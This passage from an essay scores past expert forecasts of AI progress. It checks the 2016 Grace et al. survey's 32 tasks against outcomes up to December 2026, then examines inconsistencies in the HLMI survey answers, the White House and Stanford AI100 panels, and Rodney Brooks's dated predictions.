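The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander scored the same list a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and counted 11 tasks as met. He and Levermore disagreed only on the history essay. Levermore had wanted an example of an essay written entirely by AI that got high marks, but he had found a teacher who gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. One of Levermore's readers then had ChatGPT answer the survey's own sample question, on whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave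 it 5 out of 9, a solid pass. In the same discussion, Levermore said he thought GPT-4, released in March 2023, did meet the standard.

The two judges were therefore only months apart on the essay, but changing that one judgement would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.24. Levermore had published a score of 0.19 before he changed two other judgements. With so few tasks, small disagreements can remove most of the respondents' advantage over forecasting 50% for every task.

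Alexander compared dates instead of calculating a Brier score. He found that respondents had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. Beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds was the only task AI had not achieved by the date respondents were 90% confident it would. He called this accuracy "mind-boggling", then explained why a later survey had made him doubt it.

### Laundry, the Putnam and new theorems

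The researchers expected AI to manage one physical task, folding laundry, decades before two mathematical ones, so the three together are a good test of whether they knew what would be hard. In the version of the question that asked for years, they gave AI an even chance of folding laundry within 5.5 years (by the end of 2021), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition within 35 (by 2051), and routinely proving publishable new theorems within 50 (by 2066).

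The Putnam is a six-hour exam for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems and a maximum score of 120. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives a median score of 2 and a top score of 110 for the December 2025 exam.

Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's system, AxiomProver, took the same exam. A proctor sent the problems at the start of each half, and the system wrote its proofs in Lean. It solved eight problems within the time limit and eventually all twelve. Eight correct solutions would be worth 80 points, so a student with 110 would still have beaten it under exam timing, but the survey question set no time limit. AI therefore achieved the task as worded nine and a half years after the survey. The median respondent had expected the chance of this to reach 10% only in 2031.

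Theorem-proving progressed even further ahead of its forecast date, mostly within a few months. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. By mid-August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of her own predictions for the year. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-made solutions, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. In the best-known result, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news tracker.

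The task also required the machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to generate the theorems itself. The 722 papers satisfy "routinely", and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good enough for any journal. But a human mathematician shares the credit for that proof, and Riemann posed the problem in 1859. Planned Obsolescence also mentions doubts, as of August, about whether AI agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers alone. AI has met the proving part of the task about forty years earlier than forecast, but it is less clear that it has met the requirement to choose what is worth proving.

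Respondents expected laundry folding to come first, with AI doing it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The strongest evidence that robots are close to this standard comes from the American company Sunday, which put its robot Memo into 20 homes in the autumn of 2026. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that Memo folded 1,860 items over 121 sessions without extra training for the new homes, and that it operated without human remote control for 99.8% of the working time.

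That is a good result for reliability, but the survey also required speed. In August, 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) reported that some home robots still needed several minutes to fold one garment and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of clothing, which would be unacceptable from a shop employee. In December, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots. Five years after the forecast date, robots still don't fold laundry fast enough to meet the survey's requirement.

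So AI did the two tasks that the researchers had placed decades away before it did the one they expected within six years. They had probably judged difficulty by how hard each task is for people, and far more people can learn to fold shirts than can win the Putnam. For a machine, difficulty depends a lot on whether it can practise easily and check its own work. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, so a developer can generate and test huge numbers of them. Cloth changes shape each time a robot touches it, and the robot has to recognise the new shape before it can make the next fold.

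Axiom's staff saw in a single exam how different difficulty for people is from difficulty for a machine. One fact that is obvious to a person took more than 60 lines of Lean to prove. Nearly all of the company's mathematicians failed to solve another problem, which AxiomProver solved in five hours by what the staff called brute force.

The researchers forecast at least one physical task accurately. They gave even odds that within ten years a two-legged robot would beat the fastest humans over 5 kilometres of city streets. In April 2026, almost exactly ten years later, a humanoid built by the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, steering itself. The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) gives the human record as about 57 minutes. At the robot's pace, 5 kilometres take just under twelve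 minutes, faster than anyone has run that distance.

A year earlier, the forecast had seemed very unlikely to come true. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that only six teams finished the 2025 race, all in more than two and a half hours and with operators guiding the robots throughout. The respondents had expected robots to fold laundry several years before one could win such a race, but running proved much easier to improve than handling soft objects.

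### All 32 tasks in December 2026

The table gives each forecast in two forms. "Even odds" is the median number of years until a 50% chance of success, and "by 2026" is the median probability of success within ten years. Where the last column reads "2023", it gives the judgement Levermore and Alexander agreed on that year. "Not shown" means they knew of no public demonstration, so AI may still be able to do the task.

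| Task | Even odds (years) | By 2026 | Call | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Met | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | 90% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 50% | Met | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 5 | 70% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | 40% | Not shown | 2023 |
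| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | 50% | Met | 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 5 | 50% | Met | 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | Not met on speed | 凤凰网科技 |
| Do telephone banking | 6 | 40% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 7 | 50% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 7 | 25% | Met | Alexander |
| Recognise an object seen once | 8 | 25% | Not shown | 2023 |
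| Beat the best at Go with human amounts of practice | 8.5 | 10% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 10 | 30% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 10 | 50% | Met | 2023 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 10 | 65% | Met | 2023 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 50% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Play a random game like a novice after 10 minutes | 10 | 25% | Unclear | Planned Obsolescence |
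| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 10 | 30% | Met | Associated Press |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | 50% | Met | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | 50% | Met | 2023 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 10 | 40% | Met | 2023 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | Not shown | 2023 |
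| Imitate a particular pop star | 10 | 60% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in games | 10 | 30% | Met | 2023 |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 10 | 20% | Not shown | 2023 |
| Translate a newly found language from one text | 20 | 20% | Not due | 2023 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 30 | 1% | Not due | 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5% | Met | Axiom |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 50 | 5% | Mostly met | The Information |

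AI has clearly achieved 12 of the 28 tasks that are due. Some of the judgements from 2023 are probably out of date. General models have improved so much since then that they can very likely translate as well as an untrained bilingual, which is a low standard, and recognise an object from one photograph. A well-funded lab could quite possibly build a winning Angry Birds player in a year, and perhaps no lab has cared enough to try.

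Even some of the settled judgments depend on how one reads the task's wording. In the Python task, the system was to be "given" only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models' training data includes many copies of the standard sorting programs, so the models meet the task's terms only if "given" refers to the request and not to the training.

The ten-year probabilities in the table add up to about 13 tasks, very close to the 14 that AI has met if the theorem task counts. But their Brier score is about 0.29, worse than the roughly 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by giving every task the same 40% or 50% chance. The respondents' ideas about which tasks would come first had been nearly useless in 2023, and by 2026 those ideas were making their forecasts worse.

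No single doubtful call changes this result much. If the theorem task counts as unmet, the score is 0.26. If StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, LEGO and the imitation pop song all turned out feasible and nothing else changed, the score would be about 0.23, which is still unimpressive.

The respondents who gave years were also overconfident. For nine tasks, the median year they gave for a 90% chance of AI doing the task has now passed. Well-calibrated forecasters would have got about eight of those right. Only four of the forecasts have clearly been met: poker, grouping images, sorting lists and answering factual questions. The other five are for laundry, telephone banking and three video-game tasks.

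### A separate date for every task

Grace and colleagues collected one date per task, which suited the single-task systems of 2016. They did not ask respondents whether one system might do several of the tasks, so the answers don't show whether a respondent expected 32 separate programs or a single general-purpose model.

Giving each task a separate date also leaves out how much the tasks depend on each other. Suppose ten tasks each have a 50% chance of being feasible by some year. If they are independent, there is about an 89% chance that between three and seven of them will be feasible by then. If they all depend on the same advance, either all ten will be feasible or none will. The expected number is five in both cases, and a survey that asks about one task at a time would get the same answers.

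Alexander reports that ChatGPT met five of the survey's tasks when it came out in November 2022. The 2016 respondents had given even odds that AI would answer simple factual questions by 2021 and the two harder kinds of question by 2026. Alexander dates all three question-answering tasks to 2022. Training on large amounts of text had improved AI's performance on them together.

Games are now following the same pattern, though less evenly. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic's general model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026, without special training for the game. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents using software designed for that game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. It is hard to tell from these results whether a model could learn any game in ten minutes, which was the survey's question.

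When AI achieves several tasks at once, the results are also weaker evidence about the people who forecast them. Five successes from one product are closer to one test than to five. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 instead, Levermore would have counted several fewer successes, and the respondents would have looked too optimistic even though they knew just as much about AI.

### Whether the early score was luck

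AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, most of them new. Strangely, they gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. Alexander points out that a program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, and all the judges he relied on agreed that this completed the poker task, yet the 2022 respondents gave it even odds by 2027. They also expected AI to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had learned to do both in 2021.

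The respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things AI could already do, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander tested this with the five tasks that AI could not yet do when the respondents answered, but that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. Of nine tasks that AI had achieved by the time he wrote, eight came before the year by which the respondents had given a 10% chance of success.

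Alexander suggests that people with no real model of the future choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task: about three for an easy one, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. They would give much the same answers in any year. In 2016, "five to ten years" happened to cover the arrival of capable language models, so the respondents looked prescient, but the same answer was badly wrong in 2022.

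If he is right, the forecast dates should get later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022 the median date moved three years later. This is halfway between no change, which would mean people were predicting a fixed date, and a six-year shift, which would mean they were always predicting the same number of years ahead. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), used a different method and a smaller set of tasks, and found that 15 of 18 dates had moved later since 2016.

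But even a careful forecast can move later. Suppose a task has the same chance of being achieved each year, and a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. If nobody has achieved it after six years, the 50% point is still ten years away, so a careful forecaster would move the date six years later. This could justify the delays for Angry Birds, which slipped by four years, and laundry, by five and a half.

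The delays count against the respondents only for tasks that AI had already done, because someone following progress on those tasks would not have predicted them. The forecast date for poker moved back by eight years and the date for grouping images by four and a half, when both should have moved to the present. These errors also fit the ten-year scores, in which the respondents were right about the total number of tasks but wrong about which ones. The 2016 forecasts partly held up. The respondents judged the overall pace of progress well, but their good score on individual dates in 2023 owed a lot to when the scoring took place.

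The 2022 respondents did learn from the intervening years, moving the forecast for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, a bestselling novel from 2046 to 2032 and the Putnam from 2051 to 2027. In 2023, Alexander treated these as outliers in a generally poor set of answers. The Putnam forecast now looks like one of their best, since AxiomProver solved the whole exam in December 2025. In another survey in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, respondents gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks. Across all 32, the dates moved earlier by an average of one year. The 2022 respondents predicted 2027 for laundry, which could still prove correct if a faster version of Memo arrives.

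## What surveys and official panels said about general AI

The researchers who estimated when AI would fold laundry also estimated when machines would be able to do everything. Experts answered questions about human-level or superhuman AI in three other polls before 2020, and in 2016 a White House committee and a Stanford panel each summarised the state of the field as they saw it. Most of the dates these groups gave are still in the future, but several of their claims about how AI would become more general have held up poorly.

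### Two dates for the same event

In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and those answers gave a 50% chance by 2138.

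Those dates are inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 77 years later. The plain medians that AI Impacts published have the same problem, so the method of combining answers did not cause it.

| What machines can do | Years until even odds | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
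| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% |
| One of the last occupations to go | 100 | 0% |

Taken literally, the respondents' answers imply that machines will do every task ten years before they can do AI research. The respondents also judged HLMI a thousand times more likely by 2036 than the automation of all jobs, even though HLMI would guarantee that automation.

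The order of the questions probably explains much of this. The question about all occupations came at the end of a series about particular jobs, so respondents had just been thinking about surgeons and the job they expected to be automated last. People who were asked about "every task" had no such list and may have pictured a very clever machine. Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. When asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the median respondent said in 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

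Both forecasts are still open, and they can't both describe what the researchers believed. The gap between them is longer than the wait until 2061, so anyone who quoted only the earlier date as the expert view left out most of the uncertainty. The combined forecast of respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while that of respondents who had studied in North America put it 74 years away.

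Answers to the HLMI question, like those about the 32 tasks, do not show whether researchers expected AI to stay narrow. The definition of HLMI refers to "machines", so many separate programs would together satisfy it, and a researcher who expected every AI system to remain narrow could still have answered 2061.

The survey's best evidence about breadth comes from answers to an open question on what people misunderstood about AI. AI Impacts sorted the 74 written answers into categories. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away AGI was, and nine said the same about generality or open-ended tasks. Only two said people overestimated the distance to strong AI. Some answers went into more than one category, so the 13 and the nine may overlap, and the question invited respondents to find fault with the public. Even so, almost all of these answers said people expected progress too soon.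 If members of the public did expect a single program that could talk about anything within a few years, they were closer to the truth about breadth than the nine researchers who thought this was further off. The 13 may still turn out to be right about AGI.

### How the dates moved

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers again in late 2019 and got almost the same date with an easier definition. They asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. The team also re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was too small for the change to mean much. Researchers as a group evidently did not think general AI was any nearer after GPT-2 came out earlier that year.

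GPT-3 did not change the forecast either. It was two years old by the summer of 2022, and that year's survey again gave 2060 for HLMI. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) compares this with the same survey's date for automating all occupations, which was 2116. Researchers now expected both sooner, but their answers were no more consistent, with the two dates still 69 years apart.

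More recent forecasters have tried to define AGI before predicting it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey of a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI in this survey meant surpassing the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050.

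That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though the definition excludes robots. The two groups consisted of different people, and the new definition requires expert performance where an older one might accept a typical worker's, so the later date isn't evidence that experts have lost confidence. The new forecast can at least be scored eventually. Lee contrasts it with the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of "AGI 2027", which came with no definition.

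### Which research would get there

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including the field's most cited authors and people who had attended conferences on AGI, and received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence differently from the later surveys, as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of it by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. The survey then asked which research approaches, from a long list, might contribute most to it, a more useful question than when it would arrive.

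| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms from computer science | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind. Engineers build separate parts for functions such as memory, perception and planning, and specify how they work together. This approach was a natural choice for anyone who thought general intelligence needed an overall plan. The systems that became broad after 2019 had hardly any such plan. GPT-3 combined the fourth, fifth and sixth items in the table.

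The ranking therefore partly held up. Respondents who chose neural networks or large datasets would have been much less surprised by GPT-3 than those who chose cognitive science or cognitive architectures. But the group did not dismiss neural networks, and only about 14 people separated first place from fourth. The survey also offered each ingredient separately, so we can't tell how many respondents thought the three together would be enough. Supporters of cognitive architectures can still argue that the machine Müller and Bostrom defined may need a good memory and a way of planning over months, and developers are now adding software around language models for those purposes.

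More than 40% of the replies came from people at the AGI conferences, who are more likely than most to think AGI possible, which is a reason to be careful with the survey's dates. Their large share of the replies also makes the low position of neural networks less surprising, because many people in that community were building their own architectures.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of a professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who were more sceptical. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

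Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a near threat. But the most popular answer covered any date from 2042 onward, so it grouped people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with people who expected it in 2500. He also did not ask about general AI, which could arrive well before superintelligence. The majority's forecast cannot be confirmed until the end of 2041, and even then it will not settle much.

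### The White House consensus

In October 2016, a few weeks after Etzioni's poll, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI. MIRI reproduced the passage along with parts of the public submissions to the White House. The Council's claim about method, that decades of expanding narrow AI had made "little headway", deserves a different verdict from its claim that general AI was at least decades away.

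The Council's remark about headway described the past fairly, but it was a misleading guide to how broad AI systems would become over the next few years. Engineers had long used programs that predict the next word as components of narrow systems for speech recognition and translation. OpenAI enlarged such a program, and the larger version could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic. This would have surprised someone who took the Council's remark as a forecast far more than it would have surprised the researchers who told the same officials that narrow systems would gradually become more general. Whether enlarging such programs can produce general AI is still an open question.

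The three warning signs that researchers had given the Council were a better guide than its conclusion that general AI was decades away. Two of them had at least partly appeared within four years. By 2020 language models had replaced several separate methods across much of language processing, and GPT-3 had shown a good deal of transfer learning. The remaining sign was a gradual widening of the tasks AI could do. Nobody has yet built the Council's example of this, a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.

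If "decades" means at least two, the prediction about timing can't be confirmed until late 2036. Developments since 2016 have made an earlier arrival more likely, which favours shorter forecasts from the same period, but they have not proved the prediction wrong.

The Council's phrase "at least decades" also left out some of the evidence behind it, because it turned a wide range of possible dates into a minimum. The survey the Council cited was almost certainly Müller and Bostrom's, in which the median respondent gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and even odds by 2040. People who give even odds by 2040 usually also see a real chance of arrival in the 2020s or early 2030s.

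The professional societies had encouraged the Council to be cautious. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told the White House that successes such as the Go program AlphaGo had given people the false impression that AI had general, transferable intelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said most experts agreed that AI worked well only in specialised domains. He added that broadly intelligent, superhuman AI was decades away "and might never be realized". Both men described the systems of 2016 correctly, but neither gave a reason to expect the next few years to resemble the last few, and the Council didn't ask for one in the passage it published.

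President Obama was more tentative than his officials. He told *Wired* that general AI might take 30 or 50 years, if it came at all, and he thought people would see it coming if they watched the right benchmarks.

The Council concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. This argument is much easier to accept if general AI is decades away, though it does not depend on that.

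Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the White House report understated AI's impact. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, while the report had compared it only to advances in mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that the report's writers knew better and did not want to alarm people.

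Hibbard argued that the mind has a physical basis, so engineers will eventually build brains as good as ours and then better ones. He gave no date. The Council had not denied any of that, so both sides could be right about general AI. Hibbard's claim that machines will one day do every job better and more cheaply is too vague to score. He was more specific about conversation. He wrote that the richest technology companies were working hard to let AI talk with people as well as people talk with each other, and that people would adopt talking machines as "constant, intimate companions". That prediction seems to have partly held up. Conversation became the main way people use general models, though only some of that use is "constant" or "intimate".

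### Stanford's three panels

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) recruits a new expert panel every five years to answer the same standing questions, so readers can compare the panels' answers over time. Its 2016, 2021 and 2026 reports all describe how general AI was when they were written.

AI100's first panel, whose 17 members included Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, considered life in a North American city in 2030. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel wrote that there was no "general purpose" AI and that each application needed years of focused research and its own careful construction. It expected large increases in "similarly targeted applications", such as self-driving cars and healthcare diagnostics, and discussed transport, health, education and five other areas separately.

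This was accurate about 2016 but failed as a forecast about breadth, because within seven years students, doctors and programmers were all using the same few language models, and nobody had spent years building a separate one for each group. The panel did better on robots. It expected the cost of reliable machinery to limit commercial robots to narrowly defined uses for the foreseeable future, and that has mostly been true so far.

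The panel also wrote that AI improves in small steps and does not deliver a life-changing product as "a bolt from the blue". ChatGPT was a small technical step, as the panel would have predicted, but it surprised almost everyone outside the field. The panel had claimed that both progress in the laboratory and its effect on the public would be gradual, but the effect can be abrupt even when the progress is gradual.

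The second panel published its report in September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 came out. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* still classed all of the best AI applications as narrow. Its example of a language model in use was the grammar checker in Google Docs.

But the panel chose the right technology when it called transformers a promising tool for making AI more general. A transformer is a neural network for sequences that learns how much weight to give each part of a text when interpreting another part. The panel pointed out that the same design worked on text, images and protein structures, and that it could match the best narrow systems on difficult tasks with little or no retraining. Every general-purpose language model discussed in earlier sections descends from the transformer. The panel's claim about the method held up, but it deserves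 less credit than it would have in 2016 because GPT-3 had already demonstrated the method.

The panel was more doubtful about common sense, meaning everyday knowledge, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies. It wrote that AI was "very far" from people in all of these and might never acquire common sense without a closer connection to the physical world. Language models have almost no such connection, yet they have since become useful to a great many people, which counts against the suggestion. The panel said only "might", so its suggestion has not failed outright, and robots' continuing trouble with household objects suggests that it had noticed a real problem.

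The third report, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). His description is a little generous to the second panel, because GPT-3 already existed when they wrote. It also reverses the first panel's view after only ten years, though it doesn't imply that AGI has arrived.

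The 2026 panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that scaling is running short of data and computing power and that developers are turning to reasoning instead. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists this first among the report's twelve takeaways. The panel names mathematics and software development among the fields people had believed were beyond AI's reach. It also concedes that few people, even five years ago, predicted where AI would be now.

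### How much expert agreement is worth

These groups described the AI of their own day well, but their descriptions were much less reliable when the groups or their readers treated them as forecasts. The Stanford panel was right in 2016 that each application needed years of work. That claim became misleading only when people used it to predict what AI would be like in 2025. An official who wants to know whether today's systems are general should probably trust such a panel, but should ask for separate reasons before trusting its view of the next decade.

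Agreement among several bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their memberships overlap and their opinions are therefore not independent. Etzioni ran the 2016 poll and sat on the Stanford panel that published in the same month. AAAI's panel on the future of AI research included Peter Stone, who had chaired the first Stanford panel, and Wooldridge, who went on to chair the third (AAAI, 2025). Four more of its members had served on a Stanford panel or its standing committee. This overlap isn't improper, since the field has a limited number of senior people willing to write reports.

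Experts can also believe in a consensus that doesn't exist. AI Impacts found it striking that more than half of the respondents to the 2016 survey thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although their answers varied enormously. A committee that asks such people whether their field has a consensus is likely to hear that it does. The Council would have learned more by publishing the range of probabilities. It recommended repeated surveys and forecasting tournaments for this purpose, but its own estimate in the same report was an unquantified "decades".

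Recent comparisons suggest that experts still underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. Eighteen months is a short test, and progress in that period was so fast that any optimist's forecasts would have looked better than usual. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, even though he had written them to argue that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

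## Dated predictions by individual researchers and commentators

A committee's forecast of "decades" is hard to prove wrong, but some individuals named specific years, and a few of them publicly revisited their forecasts long afterwards. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected AI to stay narrow for a long time, has the fullest record. He has been right about robots so far, but he badly underestimated how much a single program would soon be able to do. Shane Legg and Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI in the 2020s. Their forecasts once looked extreme but could still prove right.

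### How Brooks chose his dates

Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, annoyed that people could make wild claims about AI without answering for them, he published three tables of predictions, on self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He did so each January up to 2026, then retired the tables in the middle of that year because few of the predicted dates were still to come.

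He based his dates on how far a technology had come. He thought one that nobody had shown in a laboratory was a very long way off, even if physics allowed it, and one that existed only as a prototype was still a long way off. A technology might arrive fairly soon only if companies had already deployed some version at scale and the remaining work was gradual improvement. He thought people nearly always underestimate how long adoption takes. His example was IPv6, a new internet addressing system defined in 1996. By his rules he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type.

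Just below the AI table, Brooks wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things that people can do. He predicted "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning systems that each solve one problem. He estimated that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, but admitted that he had made up the number.

That was a claim about breadth, but it had no date and no row in the tables, so the yearly grading did not cover it. Within about five years it was wrong for reading, writing and programming, since one language model could do all three, though it still holds for robots. Brooks might dispute that it was wrong for those three tasks. In his January 2026 review, he described the best programming assistants as specialised language models that had made real progress in a narrow field. But developers make those assistants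 from general models that also do unrelated work.

### The end of deep learning and the "next big thing"

In his AI table, Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was over. At the start of 2020 he had found opinion pieces saying so, but few stories by reporters. A year later he wrote "So we are there", citing an article in *The Economist* about people starting to understand AI's limitations.

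This was a generous reading, because an article about the limits of a technology does not say that its era is over. The forecast was also about what journalists would write, and anyone who took it as a guide to the technology itself would have given up on deep learning just after GPT-3 came out.

A reader named Yann objected in 2018 that deep learning was like heat engines in general, which did not disappear when steam engines did. Brooks replied that only the hype would burst. He expected the techniques to remain useful, but thought AI would have a new "poster child", which applicants to the best graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning.

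Brooks expected this "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He did not know what it would be but was sure that someone was already working on it and had published papers. Brooks (2024) judged the prediction correct, because large language models had become the next big thing during 2023 and the paper that introduced the transformer had appeared in June 2017. He said he had only noticed that every earlier big thing in AI followed the same pattern, and admitted to some luck with both the date and the paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also treats the prediction as fulfilled.

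Brooks's forecast held up if the "next big thing" means the next object of excitement, which is how he explained it to Yann. The date was close, since ChatGPT came out a month before his window opened, but few people would call it the agreed big thing before 2023. The forecast did much worse as a claim about a method beyond deep learning. Brooks explained in 2026 that language models are very large deep networks.

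He also did not recognise the big thing he had forecast when he saw it. In January 2021, more than six months after GPT-3's release, he wrote that he saw no real candidates for it. In the same post he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a later model from the same family.

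In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen language models coming. He explained that he had been predicting how fast things such as research ideas, hype and large deployments move, and had never claimed to know what people would invent. The only miss he listed was the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. Language models probably belong on that list too, because nothing in his AI table described a program that could do many unrelated tasks.

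### Conversation and robots

His closest prediction was of a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and gave 2025 as the date for deployment. He thought deployment would be quick because people already had smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo at home. He applied his own rule well here, and his reasoning helps explain why ChatGPT spread rapidly, since its users already had phones and computers.

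In 2024 Brooks judged that half of the prediction had come true. ChatGPT could talk without obvious repetition, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. In 2026 he marked himself as "too optimistic". He wrote that language models would need some kind of memory for past events, and that nobody had yet made an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

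That seems too harsh, because the prediction partly held up. The 2018 wording included long-term context but not an understanding of emotions, and since 2024 ChatGPT has been able to save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. This memory is crude, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may doubt that the prose avoids recognisable patterns. But a forecaster who expected such an agent in 2025 would have been much less surprised by what companies offered that year than one who expected the Echo to stay as it was.

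Brooks was more pessimistic about robots, and those forecasts have held up better. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He predicted an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By January 2026 some home robots navigated well on one level, but Brooks knew of none suited to a family home that could handle clutter and even a single step. Memo, the robot that folded laundry in 20 homes that autumn, moves on wheels, so steps are a problem for it too.

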